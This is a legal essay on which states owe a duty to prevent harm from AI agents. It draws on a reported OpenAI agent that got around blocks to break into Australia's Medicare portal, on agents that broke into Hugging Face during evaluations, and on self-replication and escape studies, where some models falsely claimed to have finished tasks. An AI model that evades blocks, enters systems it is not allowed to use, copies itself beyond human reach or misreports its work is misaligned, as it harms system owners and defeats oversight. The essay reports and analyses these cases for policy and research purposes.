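On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI set an internal model to find figures on public spending on medicines. Among other places, it searched a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal repeatedly blocked the model, which found a way around the blocks. The model opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. It also visited three other Australian government sites during the task. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it had used those only as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI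 Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). It found the intrusion through a review of its models' behaviour that it began after agents had broken into Hugging Face in July (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI told Australia 30 days after the discovery, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The company said it had been checking the facts and finding out what information the agent had accessed (ABC News, 2026, *'Extreme concern'*).

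The message then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia reported it to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, and the responsible minister heard at the end of that week. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of it over the weekend and announced it on 24 September. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the notice arrived. Stone reports that Marles did not know whether Altman knew about the intrusion at the time.

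The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "very serious".

### What the United States knew and could do

The Lowy Institute notes that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion. There was therefore no effective control in the sense of the Nicaragua case, and the United States could be responsible only for failing to prevent the intrusion.

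As OpenAI's home state, the United States could have required the company to limit what test agents could connect to, monitor their traffic and report intrusions. OpenAI had not released the model, so it could have carried out an order to stop the run. The United States was also the host state if the servers were there. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) set up a review of the incident, and the review's *Terms of Reference* describe a "non-public OpenAI model" but do not specify where it ran. If the servers were in another country, that country's government could have had them switched off, but it would have had even less reason than Washington to know about the test.

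Knowledge is the weak point in a case against the United States. OpenAI says it did not know about the intrusion until August, and its statement does not indicate that American officials knew earlier. According to ABC News, this was probably the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government's website. The task was to look up public statistics, so even a careful regulator might not have marked it as dangerous.

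Australia could reply that the United States should have known. The evidence was in OpenAI's records from the first day, and a rule requiring developers to review their agents' traffic might have revealed it in June. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that the company was not monitoring tests satisfactorily. A company's knowledge does not count as the government's, but an inspector with the power to question staff might have heard the same warning. A state cannot use its lack of inspectors as an excuse if a reasonable government would have had them.

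American law did contain one reporting channel. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office. California's officials count as part of the United States for the purposes of state responsibility. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably did not cover an agent that read health statistics. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report such breaches. They acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

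The case against the United States becomes stronger from late July, when the Hugging Face intrusion was public and further break-ins by test agents were plainly foreseeable. Washington could have told OpenAI to search its records and warn the owners of every system its agents had entered. The company started a search without such an order, as far as its statement indicates, and found the Australian intrusion within weeks. The remaining task was to warn Australia so it could check the files the agent had left on its server. American officials could have given that warning by telephone, but only if they knew about the intrusion.

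Even with better evidence of what the United States knew, a formal claim by Australia would face other obstacles. Access to statistics and file names is hardly significant harm, and it lacks the physical consequences that the 2001 articles require. Australia would do better to rely on the Corfu Channel rule and its own sovereignty over a government server. The United States denies that due diligence is a general obligation, so the two governments would also have to argue about whether the duty existed.

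### Australia's response

Australia directed its response at the company. Albanese complained to Altman about the delay. The terms of reference cover what AI firms should have to report, how they should cooperate during an incident, and whether Australian offences and penalties are adequate. They do not cover whether the United States should have prevented the intrusion.

The same is true of the measures that followed. On 10 November, Reuters reported that the Australian government had accepted all the review's recommendations and would create an AI regulator, require companies to report breaches and consider changes to the criminal law. The news aggregator Head Topics reports in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that one option is an offence of "failure to prevent". This offence would resemble the prevention duty, but it would bind companies under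 Australian law. Head Topics also says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia supported new international standards. On 21 September, it had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI models. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for backing the call.

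Australia's choice is weak evidence of what it thinks the law is. The harm was minor, and a government may have good reasons not to accuse its closest ally of breaking international law. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected the two sides to settle the matter because Australia wants OpenAI to operate there. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University told Hall that responsibility should rest solely on the AI companies. He may be right about who should pay, but a government can still be at fault when a company is too, as in the Rhine affair.

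### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July intrusion was easier to foresee because OpenAI's agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* describes how the agents evaded technical controls, worked together through unauthorized channels and entered systems that were off limits. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets, was among the victims.

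Hugging Face noticed the attack, so it also came to light much faster than the Medicare intrusion, which stayed hidden for nearly three months. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so the United States had public notice of an attack within days. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

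Even so, the prevention duty may hardly apply. The developer and the main victim were both American, and a state owes other states no duty over damage that stays within its own borders. The duty would apply if the agents had seriously harmed a company or a server in another country, and they may have, since Information Age mentions attacks on numerous other platforms. If the agents ran on servers abroad, the host state might also have had a duty to prevent the harm, though it would have had little time to learn of an attack that was over in three days.

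Newspapers called this a loss of control. OpenAI did lose control of what its agents were doing, but it could still shut them down once it knew about them. For the prevention duty, the ability to shut them down is more important, because a government could still have stopped the agents by ordering one company to do so. The home state can therefore have an effective way to act even when an agent completely disobeys its developer.

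### Tests by a state body or a contractor

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models itself. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that one OpenAI model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of the institute's runs. The attacks were simulated and harmed no one.

If such an agent reached a real system in State D, the staff's decisions to start it and connect it to a network would count as acts of Britain, because the institute's staff are state officials. D would not need to show that Britain had supervised a private company badly. International law attributes officials' conduct to the state even when they exceed their authority. Whether everything the agent did afterwards would also count as British conduct is less certain, since scholars disagree about systems that go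 beyond their mandate, but D could still rely on the staff's own acts and omissions.

Even with attribution, D would still have to name an obligation that Britain had broken, and Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The no-harm rule could help D, because it covers a state's own activities as well as private ones. OpenAI might also be able to withdraw access to the model during the test, in which case the United States, like Britain, would have some capacity to stop the agent.

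A private evaluator hired to test a model may design the exercise, choose what the agent can connect to and hold the cloud account on which it runs. Irregular, a security company with Israeli founders, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A mistake in the setup of such a test can cause a real intrusion. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, attributed intrusions at three organizations to misconfigured evaluations.

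The contractor's state may then also have the duty. If the testers work in Israel, for example, Israel has territorial jurisdiction over them and could require them to isolate their tests from the internet. The developer's home state keeps some influence, because the developer can refuse to supply the model or cut off access to it. How much each government must do depends on the arrangement between the companies. A contractor that only writes the test questions cannot stop an agent, but one that runs the agent on its own account may be able to stop it sooner than the developer can.

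## How other treaties name one responsible state

If the prevention duty follows practical control, governments must work out which state owes it each time an AI system moves, and the water utility in State D may fail before they agree. Governments have settled this question in advance by treaty for some other dangers that travel or multiply. The responsible state may be the one that launched a satellite, registered a ship or sponsored a mining company. For modified organisms, it is the state where they were released.

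None of these treaties governs AI today. The space treaties would apply if faulty software brought down a satellite, but only because a satellite was involved. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2026) lists imperfect AI models among the possible causes of space accidents.

Without a specific treaty rule, lawyers rely on jurisdiction and control even in places that belong to no state. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. It requires states to prevent harm from activities "under their jurisdiction or control" and does not mention flags or sponsors. Anyone applying it to a particular ship still needs the law of the sea to identify the responsible state.

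### Space objects

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the conventions that followed it (United Nations, 2002) give duties to a launching state, a state of registry and an "appropriate" state, and these can be three different governments.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state pays for damage caused by a space object. A state is a launching state if it launches the object or procures the launch, or if the launch uses its territory or facility. Perry explains that if Germany and France built a satellite and launched it from Kazakhstan, there would be three launching states. If the object causes damage on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state is liable even if it took every precaution. For a collision in orbit, the claimant must prove fault. When several states took part in a launch, the victim's state can claim the full sum from any of them.

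The launching states choose one among them to enter the space object in its national register. That state, called the state of registry, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the object while it is in space.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to the prevention duty. It requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorize private space activities and supervise them continuously, but does not specify which state that is. In *Legal aspects of transfer of ownership and transfer of activities*, Kerrest ties this role to the nationality of the company operating the satellite.

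The same article makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Many space lawyers conclude that a private operator's conduct counts as the state's own. An equivalent rule for AI would remove the attribution problem, since State D could treat the developer's conduct as State A's.

Governments accepted these strict terms when the American and Soviet governments dominated spaceflight. Perry writes that the negotiators mostly worried about pieces of foreign government spacecraft falling on their territory. Strict state liability met more resistance when the International Law Commission considered it for hazardous activities in general. Pemmaraju recalls that Barboza relied on it at first, but others objected that the activities were lawful. Barboza then proposed that the operator should be liable even without fault,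 and the state only if it had failed to exercise due diligence. A launching-state rule for AI would probably meet the same objection, because private companies build most of the leading models.

### The Cosmos 954 claim

The Liability Convention has had one real test. In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's armed forces and atomic energy board searched for the pieces until October.

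Canada easily identified the responsible state. Its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), notes that the United Nations had received official notice of the launch two months before the crash. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives admitted that the debris was theirs. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it of the re-entry and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor.

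The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70 because it left out wages and equipment that it would have paid for anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent, without expressly acknowledging liability.

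The settlement left open two points that would matter for software. The first is whether the convention, which covers death, injury and damage to property, also covers clean-up costs. Perry doubts that it does, but Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. A company that has to rebuild its computers after an intrusion would face a similar dispute. The second point is whether the satellite's entry alone violated Canada's sovereignty. Canada claimed that it did, but Schwartz and Berlin consider that claim extremely weak.

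Perry finds no other use of the convention in more than fifty years. Even a government with a good claim cannot count on an enforceable award. If negotiations fail, either side can ask for a three-member commission, but its decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound.

### Satellites that change owners or break up

A launching state keeps that status for as long as the object exists. Suppose a company sells a working satellite to a foreign buyer whose government had no part in the launch. Watanabe points out that if the satellite later crashes on a town, only the seller's state is liable, even though the buyer's state controls the satellite. Watanabe would reinterpret "launching State" to correct this.

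By contrast, according to Kerrest, the buyer's state must supervise the satellite because its company now operates it, but that state cannot register the satellite and so does not acquire jurisdiction and control under the treaty. Belgium took the same view of registration in comments published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA, 2012).

Kerrest thinks the original state must therefore control foreign sales and block them if necessary. Austria and Denmark have laws on such transfers, and Perry notes that a government may permit a transfer only if the buyer promises to cover any future liability. Kerrest would also let the buyer's state register the satellite and become an additional launching state. The original state would stay liable to victims but could pass the cost on by agreement. A similar rule for AI would give State A a strong reason to control the sale of a model's weights.

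The registers are fairly complete but have gaps. States had registered 15,550 of the almost 17,000 satellites launched since the space age began (UNOOSA, 2023). A French company launched the satellite Spot-7 on an Indian rocket in 2014 and control soon passed to Azerbaijan, but no state registered it at the time.

When a satellite breaks up, the launching state is still liable for the pieces, but someone has to show where they came from. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) reports that surveillance systems track fewer than 37,000 objects, while more than 1.1 million pieces of debris are at least one centimetre across. The victim of a collision with an untracked piece may have no state to claim against.

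### Flag states

A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. On the high seas, only that state may normally exercise jurisdiction over it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters". In practice, the flag state must inspect the ship, check the crew's qualifications and investigate serious accidents.

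An owner can change flags by registering the ship elsewhere, though not during a voyage unless the ship has really changed owner or registry. The new flag state then takes over supervision. The former flag state remains responsible for its own past failures but, unlike a launching state, is not responsible for what the ship does later.

The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not say what makes a link genuine. Open registries accept ships whose owners live and work elsewhere, and they often charge lower fees and taxes. According to UN trade statistics, the three largest registries (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) together had roughly 46 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity in early 2024.

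The genuine link requirement has done little to restrict this practice. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states a test for challenging a ship's registration. A treaty adopted in 1986 would have required more substantial links, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force.

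Some open registries inspect their ships carefully, so a foreign flag does not prove that a ship is unsafe. Governments also no longer rely on the flag state alone. Since the early 1980s, groups of coastal countries have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, where officials can detain a dangerous ship whatever its flag. The state whose territory the ship has entered thus makes up for some of the failings of the state that registered it.

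Seven West African countries asked the tribunal who was responsible when foreign boats fished illegally in their exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing. In 2015 the tribunal answered that the flag state must take the necessary measures to stop its vessels from doing so, including penalties strong enough to deter them. Because this is a duty of due diligence, the flag state is not liable for each illegal catch, but it must investigate when another state reports a violation.

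The tribunal also said that the coastal state has primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing in its zone, but that this does not release the flag state from its own duty. This helps the argument that State A still owes care while the developer's system runs in State B. But the tribunal could rely on treaty provisions about flags and fisheries, whereas no treaty assigns a flag state to an AI system.

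### Sponsoring states

The seabed beyond national waters belongs to no state. Under the law of the sea convention, a company that wants to explore or mine it needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific countries, agreed to sponsor companies with a Canadian parent. Nauru then worried that it could not afford to pay if something went wrong. Its questions led the Authority's council to ask the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion.

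The Chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company complies with its contract and the convention. The state must adopt and enforce laws, because a private agreement with the company is not enough. It also has its own duties, such as applying a precautionary approach. If the state has done all this and the company still causes damage, the state is not liable. The Chamber recognized that victims might then go unpaid and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

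Nauru had hoped for lighter duties for developing countries. The Chamber held that the same general rules apply to all sponsoring states, rich or poor, because otherwise companies would set up in developing countries to escape stricter regulation. It warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest standards of environmental protection.

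The warning has had limited effect on who may act as sponsor. The Authority accepted Nauru and Tonga as sole sponsors without requiring Canada to join them, so the rule about effective control has little force. A state can end its sponsorship by giving at least six months' notice. The company must find another sponsor before the notice runs out, and the first state remains bound by obligations already accrued.

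Companies can also try to bypass the convention by applying to a state that has not joined it. The United States is not a party and issues seabed licences under its own law. In April 2025 an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian owner of Nauru's contractor, applied for US permission to mine. An AI licensing treaty would have a similar weakness if the United States or China did not join.

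### Organisms that spread

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 deals with living modified organisms, such as genetically modified crops. Exporters need the importing country's agreement before the first shipment of an organism intended for release there. When an organism crosses a border by accident, Article 17 applies to the state with jurisdiction over the place or event from which it escaped.

That state's duty begins when it knows of a release that may spread abroad and is likely to do significant harm to biological diversity, taking account of risks to human health. It must notify the countries that the organism may affect and immediately consult them so that they can decide how to respond. The notice should describe the organism, the date and circumstances of the release and the possible effects, and give a contact for questions. The duty depends on where the release happened, so it stays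 with that state even if the seed changes hands.

No international court has ruled on Article 17, and it does not bind the United States, where companies have developed many of the modified crops in use. In 2006, traces of an unapproved rice owned by Bayer turned up in commercial American rice, and the European Union restricted imports. The unapproved rice came from field trials that had ended about five years earlier. American investigators could not determine how it had entered the food supply, so even a party to the protocol might have struggled to report the circumstances of the release.

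A supplementary protocol, in force since 2018, requires governments to make operators respond to damage from modified organisms. The operator can be the developer, the exporter or anyone else who controls the organism, and national law decides which. The supplementary protocol does not make the state of release pay for damage.

Ordinary plants and animals can also do great harm after crossing a border. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires its parties, as far as possible and appropriate, to prevent the introduction of alien species that threaten ecosystems, and to control or eradicate those species. These duties fall on the state where the species arrives. In 2002 the parties adopted guiding principles that also address the state the species comes from. Under these principles, a state should recognize that activities within its jurisdiction or control may be a source of invasive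 species for other states, and should act to reduce that risk.

The principles apply even if the species is harmless at home. They also cover a state that introduces a foreign species into its own territory if the species may spread to a neighbour, so each country along the way can be responsible. However, the principles are not binding, and in 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, reported that 83 per cent of countries had no national legislation specifically on invasive species.

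### The four rules applied to States A to D

An AI treaty could adapt any of these tests. The table shows how each would apply to the example in which the developer trains its model in State A, runs it on servers in State B and loses a copy to State C.

| Existing rule | AI version | State named in the example | Effect once the copy is in State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching state | State of training | A | A stays liable for the damage in D |
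| State of registry or flag state | State of registration | Whichever state registered the system | That state must still supervise the developer but may have no power over the copy |
| Sponsoring state | State that licenses deployment | A, and also B if the developer uses a subsidiary there | The licence does not cover the copy, but its issuer answers for earlier lack of care |
| State of release under the Cartagena Protocol | State where the release occurred | B if the copy left the rented servers; A if it left the developer's offices | That state must warn C and D once it knows |

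The state-of-training rule would help D most. D would not have to prove that A was careless or could have stopped the copy, and A could not escape liability by letting the developer move abroad. If the developer had trained the model on machines in another country, that country would be liable because the training took place on its territory. A might then avoid liability, since space lawyers disagree about whether a state becomes a launching state when one of its private companies buys a launch abroad.

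But a satellite has a launch that other governments can observe, while an AI model is trained inside a data centre, and its training may have no clear end. One company may train a model in the United States and publish the weights, and another may train it further in Singapore. A treaty would have to specify which round of training counts. If it counted every round, the state where the model was first trained could be liable indefinitely for changes made by developers it did not know about.

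Identifying a copy could be easier than identifying a piece of a satellite. If C's officials seize the server, they can match an exact copy to the developer's file, and even an altered copy may retain enough of the weights to show its origin. But D usually sees only the commands that reach its network, and may not be able to tell from them which model produced them. The Registration Convention calls on states with tracking facilities to help a victim identify a space object. An AI treaty could call on A to have the developer compare its records with D's evidence.

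A registration rule would be simpler to administer, but a developer could register in a fifth state with low fees and no AI inspectors. *Saiga* suggests that a vague requirement for a genuine link would not prevent this. The treaty could instead require registration where the developer's managers and engineers work, which would normally be State A.

The larger problem is that a model, unlike a ship, can be copied. A ship is in one place at a time, and an inspector can compare it with its papers. If a hundred copies of a registered model are running, the register entry for the original does not show where they are. A warship's crew may also board a vessel on the high seas that they suspect of having no nationality. But the unregistered copy in State C is inside C's territory, so foreign officials would need C's consent to reach it.

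Sponsorship fits the period before the escape better. State A would license the developer only after putting rules and inspectors in place, and would remain responsible for supervising it while the system ran in B. If the developer formed a subsidiary in B, both states would have to sponsor the deployment, provided governments took the effective-control rule more seriously than the Seabed Authority has. This would close the gap that foreign subsidiaries create under corporate nationality.

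A seabed contract, however, covers a known company working in a known area. The copy in C has no contract, and no international authority exists to refuse it one. Sponsorship might show that A had licensed a developer with poor security, but it would not give anyone the power to switch off the copy.

The release rule applies from the moment of escape, when the other tests start to work less well. If the copy escaped from the rented servers, B would have to tell C and D what it knew. If thieves took the weights from the developer's offices, A would have that duty. If the copy then left C, C would have to warn the next country. Since the duty depends on what a state knows, a treaty would also need to make developers and data-centre companies report escapes promptly. The developer in A may know more about the copy than B's government does, so A would have to help even when the copy escaped from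 B.

Unlike an organism, the system in the example has a developer that can update it, withdraw its password or refuse its requests while it depends on the developer's servers. During that time, requiring only a warning from State A would be too little. The comparison becomes closer once the copy runs by itself, because the developer can no longer change it. Even then, the copy needs chips and electricity, so C has a better chance of stopping it than a government has of removing an insect that has settled in a forest.

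### Proposals for AI

The published proposals for AI borrow parts of these systems but don't choose a single state for every stage. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran considers strict liability, shared compensation funds and liability channelling, which directs claims to one party chosen in advance. In the nuclear treaties, that party is the plant's operator rather than its state.

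Tran does not propose a specific institution, because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are so great. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. The company's liability may be fairly clear where it offers the chatbot, but the responsibility of the model's foreign developer remains unsettled.

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed national registries for large AI models. Developers would have to tell their government about the models they were building, and could not offer them without registering. Such a registry would give State A much of the knowledge it needs to meet its duty to prevent harm, but would not by itself create any obligation from A to State D.

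Robert Trager and colleagues came closer to a sponsoring-state system the same year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international organization that would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies, as meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. Other countries could ban products made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction and refuse to sell specialized chips to that jurisdiction. The proposal drew on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, which set standards and check how well governments apply them.

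Under that plan, State A would lose its certificate if it supervised its developers badly, and losing trade might lead it to supervise them better. State B would also need certification to keep buying AI chips from countries that applied the controls. The threat of losing trade is weaker for a country that makes its own chips and has a large domestic market, and it doesn't settle who must deal with a copy already running in State C.

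## Copies that move to permissive, weak or unidentifiable hosts

By October 2026 nobody had documented an AI system that escaped its developer and kept running on machines it had no permission to use. Agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments that year, but full escape "remain[ed] hypothetical but perhaps nearby" (Sourbut, 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*). The copy in State C is therefore a forecast. Whether governments should plan for it depends on how well models can copy themselves, which researchers have tested since at least 2023.

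### Tests of self-copying

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested whether AI systems could make a running copy of themselves without help. The two best systems succeeded in 70 per cent of their trials. One of them used a model with only 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and some models with 14 billion parameters sometimes succeeded too. Models that scored higher on general ability tended to do better.

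To escape, an AI system must do more than copy itself. In 2025 the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divided escape into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, starting the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running out of human reach. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. Every model failed the test that imitated a bank's identity check. The institute also found that some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

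AI models' success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new machines. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement had appeared only in controlled and simplified environments.

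In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test in which an agent had to break into another computer, install a model there and start it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports success rates of 81 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The highest rate for the previous generation was 6 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, also reached 33 per cent while running on a single data-centre chip. A successful copy could repeat the process on another machine.

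The 81 per cent figure measures how well Opus can break in and set up a model, but it does not show that Opus can get out of Anthropic's data centres. Only the open models copied themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, commercial models such as Opus have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead.

In one run, a Qwen agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a copy in each. Palisade thought the borders would make a shutdown a "jurisdictional nightmare".

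The target computers had weak defences, and the agents knew which machines to attack. Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumed an endless supply of such targets, and Palisade called the result an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network each time an agent took over a machine.

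In October 2026, Anthropic reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks involved in self-replication but could not reliably complete the full sequence, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). GLM-5.2, a more capable open model, completed the sequence in a simplified test with some of the security removed. Anthropic projected that small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. It did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

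Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but said nobody yet knew how likely it was. Her caution seems right because, although the trend is steep and appears in tests by several groups, every success so far came in an environment that researchers had made easier than the real internet.

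### The copy's route after State B

Suppose the copy leaves the rented servers in State B and starts running on a cloud account in State C. From there it breaks into company servers in States E and F, then spreads to household devices around the world. The table shows which states each of the three tests can still identify.

| Where the copy is | Territory | Jurisdiction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
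| Leaving the rented servers in B | B | A, over the developer | A and B, if anyone notices the transfer |
| On a cloud account in C | C | A, over the developer; the cloud company's home state, over that company | C and the cloud company's home state |
| On company servers in E and F as well | C, E and F, each for its own machines | The same states as before | Each receiving state, for its own machines |
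| On household devices in many countries | Every country with an infected device | A, over the developer; the device makers' home states, over the makers | Each country for its own devices, and perhaps the makers' home states |

Once the copy has left State B's servers, State B's only remaining role is to supply any records it can. State A keeps its authority over the developer, but an order to the developer achieves less each time the copy moves.

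The copy that spread to E got there by breaking into a computer, so E is an injured state before it is a receiving state. C may then owe E the same care that it owes D. E's companies also have a strong reason to want the copy gone because it steals their computing power, unlike a criminal customer who pays a hosting company. Most governments would probably try to remove such a copy.

If duties depend on territory, each move adds another state that may have a duty to prevent harm, yet State D may still find no state that has this duty and is able and willing to carry it out. The receiving state may not know about the copy, may be unable to stop it or may refuse to. Another state's law may govern the servers, or nobody may be able to establish where the system is running.

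### States that do not know or cannot act

State C's duty to stop the copy depends on what it knows or should know. Suppose D's engineers trace the commands to a relay in another country, but the relay keeps no records, so D has no evidence to send to C. C's cloud company sees an ordinary customer who pays on time. The copy keeps running, even if nobody in this chain has been careless.

The gap is more in the evidence than in the law, because it closes as soon as D or the developer can tell C where to look. It is harder to judge what C must do if D can say only that the attack seems to come from somewhere in C's territory. C may have to ask its large data-centre companies whether they have seen anything, but it would not have to search every server in the country.

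A state that knows about the danger may still be unable to end it. In 2005, the International Court of Justice considered Uganda's complaint that Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels near the border. The Court observed that the rebels operated in a remote region where neither government had been able to stop them, so it could not conclude that Zaire's inaction amounted to toleration.

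State E can stop a copy running in its only large data centre by cutting the power, which is easier than dealing with a rebel army. But the same data centre may also host the country's payments system and hospital records, and E may have nobody who can work out which machines to isolate. E is then "unable" in the sense that the only available measure would do great harm at home. A duty of reasonable effort would not require E to shut down its hospitals to protect D's water supply, though it might require a brief interruption.

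E would at least have to accept help. If State A offered engineers who could find the copy and E refused them for no good reason, E could hardly keep arguing that it lacked the skill to find it.

The problem is worse where no government controls the territory. Armed groups hold parts of Myanmar's border with Thailand, and criminals have run large online fraud compounds there. An occupying state would have the duty to prevent harm because it controls the territory, but these armed groups are not states. In February 2025, Thailand cut the electricity, fuel and internet connections it supplied to several of these areas. The compounds switched to generators and satellite links. In October, the American company SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals for its Starlink satellite network near suspected compounds.

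Neither Thailand nor the United States had territory where the compounds were, but both had authority over something the compounds needed. The same would be true of a copy running in such a place. A state that supplies the power or the connection from its own soil has a stronger link to the danger than one that only has influence, so one could argue that Thailand had a duty. But an electricity company does not normally become part of an activity by selling power to it.

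### Bulletproof hosting

Some hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and foreign police, a practice the industry calls "bulletproof" hosting. It is the closest existing equivalent to a permissive jurisdiction for AI, because it depends on a government that could shut the company down but does not.

Russia has tolerated several of the best-known operators. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a company in Barnaul, Siberia, that had supplied servers to LockBit ransomware users. In July the United States sanctioned Aeza Group of St Petersburg, and in November the three governments sanctioned another St Petersburg company, Media Land.

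Russia was able to act against ransomware gangs when it chose to. In January 2022 its security service raided 25 addresses and detained alleged members of the REvil gang, and said it was responding to an American request.

A hosting company's servers are often in a different country from the people who run it. A day after the Zservers sanctions, Dutch police announced that they had taken 127 of the company's servers offline in Amsterdam. Its operators were in a permissive state but kept these servers in a country with fast networks, reliable power and police willing to act. Criminals want good infrastructure as much as other customers do, and an AI system would need it more.

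A willing government can also take years to act. In 2013 a Dutch businessman bought a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach in Germany and filled it with servers for drug markets and other criminal sites. German police did not raid it until September 2019. A court later convicted him and seven others of forming a criminal organization, but not of aiding their customers' individual crimes, because prosecutors could not prove they had known of each one. If the operators of such a business can plausibly deny knowing what their customers do, it will be even harder to prove that a government knew.

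In announcing the sanctions, the three governments accused the companies and the people who ran them. British ministers also harshly criticized the Russian government, but the three governments did not publicly base the measures on a Russian breach of due diligence. President Biden did not allege such a breach either when he warned Russia in 2021, although, according to Just Security, he answered "Yes" when reporters asked whether the United States might attack the servers behind the ransomware.

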